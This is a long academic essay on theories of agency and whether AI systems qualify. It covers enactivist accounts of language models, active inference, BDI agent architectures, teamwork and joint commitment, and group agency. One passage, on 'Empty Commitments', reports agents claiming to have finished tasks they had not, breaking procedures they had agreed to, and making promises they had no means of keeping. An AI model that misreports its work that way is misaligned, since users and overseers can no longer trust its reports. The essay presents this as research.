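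Real bacteria fit this description less neatly. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, so its sensors respond to certain molecules whether or not they benefit it. Barandiaran and colleagues specify a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, and they leave open whether behaviour counts as action when it comes from a mechanism, such as a reflex, that works independently of the rest of the organism but still helps it. If it doesn't, much of what bacteria do may not be action. If it does, an organism's needs don't have to guide its behaviour from moment to moment, and it becomes harder to explain what a machine with well-chosen sensors lacks.

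### From metabolism to habits

In their 2009 paper, Barandiaran and colleagues treat being alive as sufficient for agency but not necessary, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their account as requiring metabolism. On their view, any self-sustaining network of processes could provide the individuality and norms that agency requires, and they suggest that habits might form such a network.

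Suppose a man walks to the same café every morning, reads the newspaper and argues about it with the owner. He reads the paper because he is at the café, and he goes to the café partly for the argument. Each repetition makes the next more likely, and the habits would fade if he stopped long enough. When the café closes for two weeks, he feels something is wrong and looks for another, although his body is in no danger. On this account, his norm comes from the need to keep a way of life going. Habits can even harm the body, as smoking does.

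In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) describe people as a "mesh of habits" whose identity depends on what they do. A philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right is maintaining her life as a philosopher, even though she isn't meeting a biological need. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces this development from protocells (very simple cell-like systems) to human autonomy.

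This extension makes the theory much more believable as an account of people. It also means that a machine can't be ruled out as an agent just because it has no metabolism. The 2009 paper recommends robots as a way to study agency of this kind.

### Why language models are called interlocutor automata

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. The first requirement the models fail is individuality, because it is hard to decide what the individual would be. It might be the text being processed, the model's stored numbers or the hardware, but the text only passes through, answering a question leaves the numbers unchanged, and the hardware would run the same way whatever it was processing. People build, power and repair the system, and nothing the model writes helps to produce it.

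They argue that the model also has no norms of its own. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the error in its predictions, but engineers chose how to measure that error. After training, nothing is at stake for the model, since a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice runs just as well as before.

A language model's output still has a purposeful structure, because people wrote the training texts for all sorts of purposes. A recipe from a model, for example, lists the ingredients first and ends with a finished dish. Barandiaran and Almendros call such output "purpose-structured". They also call it "purpose-bounded", because further training keeps it within limits that make sense to people.

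They are less definite about interactional asymmetry. A prompt starts the model off, rather like a push that sends a ball rolling downhill. But the model's own words become part of its input, so it partly shapes what it responds to next. Turning the model into a language-model agent takes this further.

Barandiaran and Almendros therefore classify language models as automata, which carry out complicated operations without supervision but don't define their own identity or norms. They call the model an "interlocutor" both because it takes part in conversations and because it is an intermediary between its users and an enormous quantity of human writing, a "library-that-talks". Users contribute by treating the model as a partner, much as people hold imaginary conversations with absent friends. The model's replies are real, but in the authors' view no agent produces them. Facal reports that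 at the IVADO symposium, Barandiaran summed up current AI as intelligence without agency.

Even without agency, these systems differ from ordinary tools. When a writer accepts an automatic suggestion and regards the sentence as her own, part of her intention was formed outside her. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency, because it falls between thinking in one's head and using a passive aid such as a notebook.

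### What better performance changes

Some of the paper's evidence is out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros wrote that models were still far behind people on tests of agent-like tasks, and that errors build up when nobody is there to correct them. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and no errors are corrected, a 50-step task succeeds about 36% of the time (0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.36). But OpenAI's figures on research tasks show that agents have since become much better at working without help.

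Better performance on long tasks doesn't affect the argument about individuality, because an agent doesn't produce itself by completing a long task. Even if a model trained its own successor, it would be making another system, not maintaining itself. The point that engineers choose the measure of error doesn't depend on performance either.

As part of their case that models have no norms of their own, Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, and that it often gets stuck repeating itself. But a current coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the fault without being asked. Barandiaran and Almendros could reasonably reply that the agent is still following a norm that came from its developers and users, but their argument would then depend entirely on where the norm came from, not on how the agent behaves.

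Of the conditions for agency, artificial agents are most likely to meet the asymmetry condition as they improve, and its proponents had already partly conceded that condition. Some agents now start work on a scheduled signal, though someone else usually sets the schedule. The remaining claim is that an agent must sustain itself and get its norms from doing so. Better performance can't refute that claim, but it removes evidence that might have persuaded someone who didn't already accept it.

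### Two kinds of body

People often put the objection more simply by saying that an agent needs a body. This can mean two things. For Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, it is the fairly modest requirement that agents be able to sense and manipulate the world they inhabit. Miller accepts that some AI models are already low-level agents and that a program can be an agent within the limited world of a simple game, although high-level agency needs more.

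When enactivists say that an agent needs a body, they usually mean a living one. A language model that controls a robot with cameras and arms can meet the more modest requirement of having a physical body, and Barandiaran and Almendros note that engineers are quickly combining language models with robots. But if technicians build and repair the robot, it still does nothing to sustain itself. Cameras and arms could make the system much better at fetching a glass of water without giving it a greater stake in the outcome.

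### Why should survival be the source of norms?

Functionalists define mental states and agency by the role that a system's states play in producing its behaviour, whether or not the system is alive. They can point out that plenty of behaviour is bad for the individual's survival. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies, and a salmon may swim hundreds of miles upstream, spawn and die. It would be strange to deny that these animals act.

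Enactivists can more easily explain a woman on hunger strike. She puts her metabolism at risk to sustain a political identity, which is the kind of self-maintenance that habits make possible. This explanation doesn't help much with the bee. An enactivist could say that the self-maintaining individual is the colony, but then the sting seems to be the colony's action rather than the bee's.

The answer about the hunger striker also has a problem. If sticking to any commitment counts as maintaining an identity, every goal is a form of self-maintenance and the requirement excludes nothing. Enactivists can avoid this by insisting that her commitment would fade if she stopped acting on it. But people seem to keep caring about some things even when they can't act on them. For example, a man may care all his life about a brother in prison abroad for whom he can do nothing.

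Another difficulty is explaining why what a system needs is good for it. A candle flame sustains itself, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the burning vapour produces more heat. It needs oxygen, but few people would say that oxygen matters to it. Enactivists can answer that a flame isn't adaptive, because it doesn't burn lower to make the oxygen last. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, but its own existence doesn't depend on that temperature. Organisms differ from both because they regulate the conditions on which they themselves depend.

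It is much less clear whether this also turns a need into a value. Barrett traces the problem to Weber and Varela's 2002 paper, and argues that later work on adaptivity clarified how living things make sense of their surroundings but didn't settle what value is.

### A robot that repairs itself

A robot might charge itself from sunlight, look for scrap metal when a wheel is wearing out, and make and fit its own spare parts, including parts for the equipment that makes them. It is hard to see how this view could exclude such a robot, and its defenders don't need to. Maturana and Varela allowed components of any kind, and Barandiaran and colleagues allowed agents that aren't alive. Laboratories freeze bacteria and revive them decades later, so the robot's ability to spend a year switched off without harm doesn't seem to be a reason to exclude it either.

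Suppose the robot also searches collapsed buildings for survivors. By the 2009 definition, it is an agent when it fetches a new wheel but not when it digs out a child, because only the wheel helps to maintain it. The digging may take far more planning and skill, so to a functionalist it seems the clearer case of agency.

An enactivist might reply that the rescue can't matter to the robot, which will be fine whether or not the child survives. But a human rescuer will usually be fine too. If failure matters to her because rescuing people is part of who she is, then we should ask whether the robot's rescue work could belong to a self-sustaining network of habits, which depends on how the robot is organised. An enactivist might also reply that the definition covers only one kind of agency. Barandiaran and colleagues say they don't expect it to fit every legitimate use of the word. This is sensible,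 but it means that failing their conditions doesn't by itself show that a system never acts.

Software might also qualify in time. If the calendar assistant did paid work, rented the computers it runs on and moved to new ones when they began to fail, its continued operation would depend on what it did. Its files wouldn't decay if it stopped, so it would still be less precarious than a cell. Barandiaran and Almendros don't think today's language models are like this, but they don't rule out that digital systems will develop a form of agency.

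### Active inference

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is an attempt to describe self-maintenance mathematically. Living things stay within a narrow range of states. A person's temperature, for example, is usually close to 37°C and almost never 41°C. The surprise of an observation *o*, −ln *P*(*o*), measures how unexpected it is. If a reading near 37°C has a probability of 0.5 and one near 41°C has a probability of 0.001, their surprises are 0.69 and 6.9. Staying alive then means keeping surprise low on average. Because surprise is often too hard to calculate, the theory uses free energy, which is easier to work with and never lower than the surprise.

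To choose a policy π, the system minimises its expected free energy:

*G*(π) = −(expected information gain) − (expected value of ln *P*(*o*))

*P*(*o*) now represents what the system prefers to observe. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use this as an account of agency in Davidson's style, in which the system's probabilities about the world are its beliefs and *P*(*o*) represents its desires. In their example, the possible outcomes in a T-shaped maze include cheese and an electric shock, and the agent can consult a cue before choosing an arm. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, with the shock in the other, and *P*(*o*) is 0.9 for cheese and 0.01 for a shock. An agent that picks an arm blindly can expect an average surprise of 2.36 in that arm. If it first learns from a reliable cue where the cheese is, it can expect 0.11.

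Critics often complain that this mathematics applies to far too much. A stone also stays within a narrow range of states, and we can say that a thermostat "expects" 20 degrees. If we choose the preferences after seeing the behaviour, we can describe almost anything as pursuing them, just as we can describe a rock as maximising utility. Vicente Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that the theory appears general because it extends the language of statistical inference to every domain. Barandiaran and Almendros see some similarities between active inference and their own view, but note that critics have raised severe objections to treating the two as the same.

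Wilson and colleagues give a partial answer by grading agency instead of attributing it to everything equally. Their measure, empowerment, is how much information an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe next. A stone has no actions and scores zero, and a thermostat with two commands scores at most one bit per step.

But this measure no longer has much to do with self-maintenance. In Wilson and colleagues' model, the preferences are numbers that someone else can set, and they suggest that controlling more capable agents will increasingly mean adjusting those numbers. Barandiaran and colleagues had concluded that a system that satisfies only norms imposed from outside shouldn't even be treated as a model of agency.

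## Software agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions, from 1987

Active inference, like Davidson's theory, explains agency with beliefs and desires. Bratman (1987) argued that people also have intentions, and that these can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. His book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* was about human beings, but within a few years programmers were using its ideas to design software for managing air traffic.

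### Why an intention is more than a desire and a belief

Suppose Nadia wants to visit her sister in Leeds on Saturday. The train and the coach cost about the same and suit her equally well. On Monday she decides to take the train.

Nadia's desires and beliefs didn't favour the train, so they don't explain why she behaves differently once she has decided. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, calls people "planning creatures" and notes that we sometimes settle on one of several equally attractive options. After Monday, Nadia stops comparing timetables and has new problems to solve, such as buying a ticket and finding someone to feed the cat. She turns down a friend's invitation to lunch on Saturday, although she would enjoy it. She can reasonably *want* to be both at the lunch and in Leeds, but not *intend* both.

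Her intention also resists reconsideration. On Wednesday the coach company emails her an offer of £2 off. On Monday that would have made her choose the coach, but now she deletes the email without thinking about it. If she reopened the question whenever she learned something new, she would spend all week on it, and her sister couldn't plan to meet the train. She should still reconsider if the line floods.

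One objection is that Nadia's beliefs did change on Monday, because she now believes she will take the train. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, argue that an intention is a belief that one will do something, held on the basis of practical reasoning. Their view has difficulty with a man who intends to get up at six but knows that he nearly always sleeps through his alarm. They could reply that he only intends to try. Even if they are right, the belief still has to settle questions and exclude other options, so an artificial planner would need a state that does what Bratman describes.

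Bratman, Israel and Pollack sketched such a planner in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). Like Simon, they were interested in agents with limited time to think, and they used plans to limit how much further reasoning the agent does.

### A robot with a blood sample

According to the philosopher John Pollock's *Planning Agents*, the first working program built on beliefs, desires and intentions was the Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987. In later theoretical work, Cohen and Levesque's *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990) analysed intentions in terms of goals that an agent may drop only under certain conditions. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) instead followed Bratman and treated intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire, the three attitudes that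 give the architecture its initials.

Their logic represents each way the world might be as a tree whose branches are the agent's possible futures. An agent believes something if it is true in every tree the agent considers possible. Goals and intentions each have their own set of trees, with some branches removed. This allows an agent to intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that pain is inevitable, without intending the pain. A drawback is that the agent also intends every logical truth, such as that it will either rain or not rain.

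*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) sets out the cycle that a program based on this theory repeats. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital robot to take a blood sample to the third-floor laboratory.

1. *Generate options.* The program reads the request and searches its library for plans that fit. It finds two, one using the lift and one using a long ramp.
2. *Deliberate.* It selects the lift, which is faster.
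3. *Update intentions.* It adds the delivery, with the lift plan attached, to its list of intentions.
4. *Act.* It carries out one action, driving to the lift.
5. *Collect new events.* A message arrives that the lift has broken down.
6. *Drop whatever has succeeded.* The sample isn't in the laboratory yet, so the delivery stays.
7. *Drop whatever has become impossible.* The lift plan goes, but the delivery stays because the ramp is still open.

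On the next cycle the program looks for another way to deliver the sample and selects the ramp. Its plan has changed but its intention has not, just as Nadia would still intend to visit her sister if she had to switch to the coach.

Rao and Georgeff distinguish agents by when they give up an intention:

| Commitment | The robot intends to deliver the sample until | If the sample smashes | If the doctor cancels the test |
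|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has delivered it | Keeps the intention | Keeps the intention |
| Single-minded | It believes that, or stops believing delivery is possible | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Open-minded | It believes that, or stops having delivery as a goal | Drops it | Drops it |

The open-minded robot drops the intention when the sample smashes because, in this logic, an agent can only have goals that it believes it can achieve. By the same rule, a blindly committed robot that still intends to deliver the smashed sample must also believe that it can, so it has to reject the evidence that the sample is smashed. Under another axiom, no intention lasts for ever, so a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff point out that their proof of this doesn't depend on whether the agent acts on its intentions. The agent will really have succeeded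 only if its beliefs are true.

Single-minded commitment proved useful in practice. In 1995, Sydney airport was testing OASIS, a system that ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. Its scheduling agent chose a landing order and kept to it until every aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A conventional program would carry on to the end even if conditions changed. An agent following classical decision theory would recalculate the whole order whenever the wind changed, and the wind could change again during the calculation.

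This compromise depends on the system noticing which changes matter. Rao and Georgeff assume that a system can detect potentially significant changes instantly, which is plausible for an aircraft's arrival time but much less so for the contents of someone's inbox. Their 1991 theory also leaves out how agents form intentions and when they should reconsider them, so it covers what happens between Nadia's decision and her journey better than the decision itself. Other researchers extended the approach to intentions that several agents share.

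### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought robots could do without most of this machinery. One of his group's robots, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans. Part of its control system steered it until a can was in front of it, but sent no message to the arm. A separate rule made the arm start reaching when the wheels stopped turning. Herbert picked up cans because these separate connections between sensing and movement worked well together, without a central store of beliefs or a plan.

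Critics thought Brooks rejected all representation. A retrospective on his work, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply that he rejected explicit representations of goals but allowed partial models of the world.

Herbert's behaviour was directed at a goal and adapted to whatever it met, so it is a good candidate for minimal agency. It shows that a machine can pursue a goal that isn't written down anywhere inside it. It may also show that a system can act without beliefs, but that depends on what beliefs are. On Dennett's view, Herbert can believe there is a can ahead even though no file inside it records this.

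It is harder to see how this approach would explain why Nadia buys a ticket on Monday because of where she will be on Saturday. Nothing around her on Monday prompts the purchase, so she needs some lasting record of the plan. Many engineers combined the two approaches. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) gives the example of TouringMachines, a 1992 design with one layer for quick reactions, one for planning and one to manage conflicts between them.

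Oren Etzioni objected to Brooks's insistence on robots. His *Intelligence without Robots* argues that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experiments in them are cheaper. If a program can be an agent without a robot's body, researchers need a criterion for which programs count as agents.

### Two spell checkers

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, gave a weak and a strong definition of an agent. An agent in the weak sense operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state. It communicates with other agents or people, responds promptly to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. An agent in the strong sense is also designed or described in terms usually applied to humans, such as belief and intention.

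Even very simple devices can be described as having beliefs. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who pointed out that one can coherently treat a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. They accept his explanation that this seems absurd because we already understand the switch well enough to describe it more simply.

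Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, proposed a definition to separate agents from ordinary software. Under it, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time. It pursues its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. The agenda requirement is easy to meet, since designers can supply the goals. Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat qualifies, as the simplest sort of agent. A payroll program doesn't, because its payslips don't normally affect its later input, and because it stops after each run until someone starts it again.

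They apply the same reasoning to spell checkers. One that runs on command is typically not an agent, but one that watches the user type and corrects mistakes as they appear might well be. Both could use the same dictionary and the same rule for changing "teh" to "the". If the user set a timer to run the on-command checker every second, it would be hard to say how it differed from the one that watches. Agency on this definition depends on how a program is connected to its surroundings over time, so a program can become an agent without getting better at spelling. Frankfurt's idea of guidance also requires a continuing readiness to correct what is happening. A checker that only underlines mistakes is a borderline case, because it changes the text it will read later only if the typist responds.

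The spell checker that runs on command clearly fails Wooldridge and Jennings's weak definition of agency, because it never takes the initiative. The continuous one responds promptly and needs no supervision, but it probably fails too, because it only reacts to each word and its red underlines are not much like the agent-communication language they had in mind. Their communication requirement suits the networked software they were surveying, but it seems too strict as a general condition on agency, since it is hard to see why a solitary animal would have to communicate to act.

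A programmer could easily satisfy the extra condition in the strong definition. She could rewrite either spell checker to use variables called "belief" (that "teh" is a mistake), "desire" (text without mistakes) and "intention" (replace "teh" with "the") without changing which words it corrects.

### Is a variable called "intention" an intention?

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues against naming parts of their programs after mental abilities, because the names made it easy to overlook what the programs couldn't do. The spell checker would work just as well if the programmer renamed her third variable "G0034".

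The word "agent" carries a similar risk. In *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, van Lier (2023) accepts that scientists currently seem to be following a convention when they call their AI systems agents. She defends the word partly because it shows what they are trying to build. That may be a good reason to use it in a research proposal, but it isn't evidence that the finished system is an agent.

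Rao and Georgeff say that a system designed in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not contain a separate data structure for each. They used separate structures because these make a system easier to build and check, and help it communicate with people. In their working programs, an intention was a run-time stack, which software ordinarily uses to track unfinished tasks. The hospital robot's stack would have "deliver the sample" at the bottom and "take the lift" above it.

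A better test is whether the stack does what Nadia's intention does. The stack makes the program look for a way to deliver the sample, and it stays in place when the lift breaks down. It should also rule out conflicting tasks. If the robot agrees to wait beside a patient's bed for an hour while the sample spoils, the stack is missing an important part of what an intention does. The spell checker's variable does almost none of this, since it disappears as soon as the program replaces the word.

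The stack also lets the robot answer Anscombe's question "Why?" fairly well. If someone asks why it is going to the lift, it can report the entry below, which is controlling its movements at that moment. This is better than reconstructing a reason afterwards from a log. Searle would still deny that the entry has any meaning of its own, and Barandiaran and colleagues would deny that the delivery matters to the robot. But these objections apply equally to the robot's beliefs and desires, so someone who accepts that it has those has little reason to deny that it has intentions.

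### Plans that language models write

A language-model agent can write its plan in ordinary sentences. The calendar assistant might write that it will list Thursday's events, ask the supplier to move the meeting and then report to the user. The plan can affect later steps, but nothing guarantees the model will follow it.

Some designers therefore put the commitment in the surrounding program. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends letting the model draft plans while explicit rules determine when the system adopts, monitors and revises them. A rule might require the user's approval before a draft becomes an intention. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, a hybrid that keeps the older cycle but states its beliefs and plans in natural language. A language-inference model checks whether a plan's conditions follow from the system's beliefs.

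*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) stores each pending intention as a record:

*m* = ⟨id, *g*, *c*, ω, *P*⟩

Here *g* is the objective, *c* is an optional condition for activating it, ω indicates whether it applies once or repeatedly, and *P* points to the observations that support it. For example, the assistant might store the objective of finding a new meeting date, with the supplier's next email as the condition. The record stays until the matter is resolved, even if nobody mentions it again, and the program keeps the supporting observations when it deletes old memories. The record doesn't have to include how the assistant will find a date, so it is a partial plan, like Nadia's on Monday.

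Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures with about fifty modern systems and rated from 0 to 4 how fully the modern ones reproduce older mechanisms. They give a stored intention record as an example of level 2, where the structure exists but doesn't automatically control what the system does. To reach level 3, the record would need a trigger that carries out the control action. They found no system that fully combined lasting intentions, rules for reconsidering them, and control over which method the agent uses.

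An agent's statement of intent may have no effect if the program doesn't record it. An assistant might write "I'll check on Friday whether he has replied" even though the program has stored no reminder and nothing will start it on Friday. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that agents have no means of keeping, and cites other work in which agents agreed to follow a procedure and then broke it, or claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't. Whether the language model itself has intentions is a further question, but in the Friday example the program stores no data structure that could count as one.

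*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, and checked every step against a hidden formal description of the task. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan in advance, but no set-up solved more than 40% when it acted step by step. Acting step by step should have been no harder, since an agent could have written the whole plan first and then carried it out. The test was strict, because a single disallowed action ended the attempt. At least one of the models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was also old by 2026, so newer models would probably do better.

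The systems recognised impossible tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts. This could be blind commitment, but a single-minded agent would also keep going if it wrongly believed that it could succeed. The agents changed things far more often than they checked the current state, so many of them may not have found out that the task was impossible, and a rule for dropping impossible intentions wouldn't help them until they checked.

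## Groups of agents and groups as agents, from 1990

An agent that doesn't notice its task is impossible wastes time. In a team, it may keep doing so even after a teammate finds out, unless the teammate tells it. Designers of agent teams therefore need to know what acting together involves. A separate question is whether a team can itself be an agent, with beliefs and goals beyond those of its members. Two people carrying a piano downstairs act together without forming a third agent. When a company sues a supplier, it is more tempting to think that the company itself has acted.

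### Driving in convoy

Drivers in a convoy are a team, but drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they coordinate by following signs and rules. Cohen and Levesque use this contrast in *Teamwork* (1991) to argue that joint activity depends on mental states the participants share. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes had already worked out a formal definition in *On Acting Together* (1990).

Suppose Anna and Ben are driving in convoy, with Anna leading Ben home until he recognises the way. Each intends to play their part as long as the other does, and both know this, but that isn't enough to keep the convoy together. If Anna realises that she has forgotten where Ben lives, she has to give up her intention to lead him there, and nothing in their arrangement stops her from driving off without telling him. The convoy can also fail when neither of them discovers a problem like this. If Ben pulls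 over with engine trouble, Anna may conclude that he now knows the way. Ben can foresee this, so he may be afraid to pull over.

Treating the pair as a single agent and replacing belief with mutual belief doesn't solve the problem. Two people mutually believe something if both believe it, both believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. The pair would have to keep their goal until they mutually believed that they had reached it or never would, but Anna must drop it as soon as she alone discovers that it is hopeless.

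Levesque and colleagues solve this with a weaker state that survives private discoveries. Anna has *p* as a *weak goal* if one of these is true:

- She doesn't believe *p* yet, and she wants it to become true.
- She believes *p* is true, and she wants herself and Ben to mutually believe this.
- She believes *p* will never be true, and she wants them to mutually believe that.

Anna and Ben are jointly committed to *p* if they mutually believe that *p* isn't true yet and that both of them want it. They must also keep mutually believing that each has *p* at least as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that *p* is true or never will be. Optionally, the commitment also ends if they agree that their reason for pursuing *p* has gone.

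This is where the duty to tell one's partners comes from. If Ben recognises his street, he no longer has the goal of being led home, but he is now committed to letting Anna know, perhaps by flashing his lights. This duty is part of being jointly committed, not a moral duty. The same would apply to two coding agents, one writing a patch and the other testing it. If the tester finds that the patch needs a library that no longer exists, it has to tell the writer rather than just stop working.

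The definition also requires members to keep going when they only suspect that a partner has given up. Levesque and colleagues defend this because a partner who knows the work is futile is committed to saying so, and because the project would collapse if everyone stopped at the first doubt. Suspicion at the outset is more damaging, since if one side of a treaty doubts that the other wants what the treaty is meant to achieve, the two sides have no mutual belief and so no joint commitment.

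Mutual belief is hard for agents to establish by exchanging messages. If the tester emails the writer, it doesn't know whether the email arrived. The writer can confirm, but then the writer doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and no number of further messages removes the doubt completely. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that members can always reach the correct mutual belief. Real teams usually stop after one confirmation and get on with the work, which suggests that a weaker condition than mutual belief is normally enough.

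### Interlocking plans

Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, requires less for shared intention, which he builds out of individual intentions like Nadia's plan to take the train to Leeds. Suppose two people share an intention to travel to Boston together. Each intends that they both go, not just that she goes herself. Each also intends that the trip come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out taking the other person there in the boot of a car. They intend to follow plans that fit together and to respond to each other along the way. One can plan to fly in the morning while the other leaves the time open, but they can't insist on different days. Other things being equal, each will keep her intention if and only if the other does.

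Finally, all this must be largely out in the open, meaning that each agent has evidence from which she could know what the other intends. Bratman's 1993 version required common knowledge, according to the teaching site Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, and common knowledge has the same endless layers as mutual belief. The newer condition is easier to apply to software, because two agents that can read each other's plans in a shared file have the evidence even if neither has worked out what the other believes about its beliefs.

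Bratman argues that a person can intend what *we* do even though she doesn't control what the other person does. If each person's intention depends on the other's, each can be fairly confident that the trip will happen if she continues to intend it. He also denies that sharing an intention always creates obligations. The members of a string quartet could all be admirers of Ayn Rand who insist that they owe one another nothing, and still share an intention to play together.

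The two accounts differ on what happens when someone loses interest. If Bratman's traveller learns that her companion has dropped the plan, her own intention will normally lapse. Under the 1990 definition, Anna can't give up the goal merely because she thinks Ben has. She must continue until they both agree that it has been achieved or is hopeless, or until the release clause applies. This requirement makes a team more stable but also slower to disband.

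Bratman offers sufficient conditions for acting together, not necessary ones, so a team of language-model agents that fails them might still act together. Neither his account nor that of Levesque and colleagues posits an agent beyond the group's members. Levesque and colleagues remark that a convoy appears to act as a single agent with its own beliefs and goals, but they explain this by the drivers' mental states.

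### A panel that contradicts itself

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that joint action isn't enough for a group agent. When workers go on strike, the agents are still the individual workers, even if they all share an intention. For List, an intentional agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. He thinks some firms, courts and states meet these conditions, and argues that social scientists can't do without this assumption. Economists explain a firm's prices by its pursuit of profit, and scholars of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. List is a realist about the intentional stance, so he holds that if we need to attribute agency to a group to explain what it does, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it really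 is an agent.

Philip Pettit and List showed that a group's beliefs can't always be whatever most of its members believe. Suppose three AI agents review a software patch. They vote on whether it works, whether it is safe, and whether to release it, and all three accept that they should release it if and only if it works and is safe.

| | Works? | Safe? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
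| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, a group's majority votes are inconsistent even though each member's views are consistent. Suppose a panel of three agents agrees that a patch should be released if it works and is safe. The panel can still vote two to one that the patch works, two to one that it is safe, and two to one that it should not be released.

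List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that no procedure for combining members' judgments, majority voting included, can do all four things we might want: accept any combination of consistent opinions, give each member equal weight, treat every proposition alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of judgments. Treating every proposition alike means that the group's view on a proposition depends only on the members' views on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

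The example shows why. If members have equal weight and the procedure treats every proposition alike, whether the panel accepts a proposition depends only on how many members support it. "It works", "it is safe" and "don't release it" each have two supporters, so if two are enough, the panel accepts all three and contradicts itself. The opposite propositions, "it doesn't work", "it isn't safe" and "release it", have one supporter each. A procedure that accepted propositions with one supporter and rejected those with two would accept these three, which are also inconsistent. If one supporter and two supporters are both enough, the panel believes both that the patch works and that it doesn't, and if neither is enough, the panel has no view on any of the three questions.

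So the panel has to give something up:

| Procedure | Decision | What the panel gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on "works" and "safe", then apply the rule | Release | Its decision no longer depends only on the members' views about releasing |
| Vote only on releasing | Don't release | It has no view on whether the patch works or is safe |
| Let agent A decide | Release | Members no longer have equal weight |

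Another way out is to exclude some combinations of opinions. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves that majority voting stays consistent if the members can line up so that, on each proposition, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The three agents can't do this, because each is alone on one question and so would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. If C also thought the patch unsafe, they could stand in the order A, B, C, and the majority would share B's opinions. But a designer usually can't guarantee that reviewers' opinions will fit this pattern.

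A panel that votes only on whether to release the patch would struggle to answer Anscombe's question "Why?". It could report that two members were against, but it would have no collective reason for holding the patch back, since most members think it works and most think it is safe. If the panel votes separately on whether the patch works and whether it is safe, it does have a reason for its decision, but it releases a patch that two of its three members would hold back.

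With a third requirement, such as that the patch is documented, the panel can release a patch that every member voted against. If A thinks it doesn't work, B thinks it isn't safe and C thinks it isn't documented, each requirement still passes by two votes to one. List mentions extreme cases of this kind, in which no member shares the group's attitude. They are good evidence that a group's judgment on a proposition can't be inferred from its members' judgments on that proposition alone, although it still depends entirely on all their votes taken together.

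However, this doesn't yet show that the panel is an agent. A spreadsheet could apply the same rule to three columns of votes. Since the rule explains everything the panel does, attributing beliefs and goals to it adds very little, and by List's standard the panel should fail along with the thermostat. It would be a better candidate if it remembered its past decisions, noticed when a release had broken something, and adjusted its later judgments accordingly. Then someone might need to know the panel's goals to predict what it would do next.

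### Corporations and AI systems

List's 2021 paper also compares group agents with AI systems. Both are goal-directed agents distinct from any individual human, and both can make decisions with serious consequences. He suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence, one whose hardware is social instead of electronic. On this view, a company's rules for gathering reports, voting and signing contracts serve as its program. Functionalists can easily accept this because they don't think agency depends on what an agent is made of.

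List himself notes a difference between companies and AI systems. A company is made up of people, so its attitudes and actions depend on theirs at the time, whereas people usually only create an AI system and start it running. He therefore needs the impossibility theorem for companies but not for AI, because an opponent might accept that a company's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes and conclude that they are nothing more. This conclusion is less tempting for a program running overnight, whose designers may have no attitude at all to the file it is editing.

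*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, applies this difference to the question of responsibility. A company is made up of its members, and its structure makes some of them, such as directors, the natural people to answer for it. An AI system has no such members. A medical program that keeps learning after its sale, for example, may change in ways that its programmers can't follow and the hospital can't detect. This is a strong objection to copying rules from company law, but it doesn't count against the narrower claim that both kinds of system can be intentional agents.

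Enactivists could dispute that narrower claim. A company's sales pay its staff, the staff produce what it sells, and the network breaks down if either stops for long. This is closer to the self-sustaining network that Barandiaran and colleagues require than anything in a language model. Someone might therefore accept companies as agents while rejecting today's AI systems. An enactivist would still have to explain how the company differs from the network of its employees' habits.

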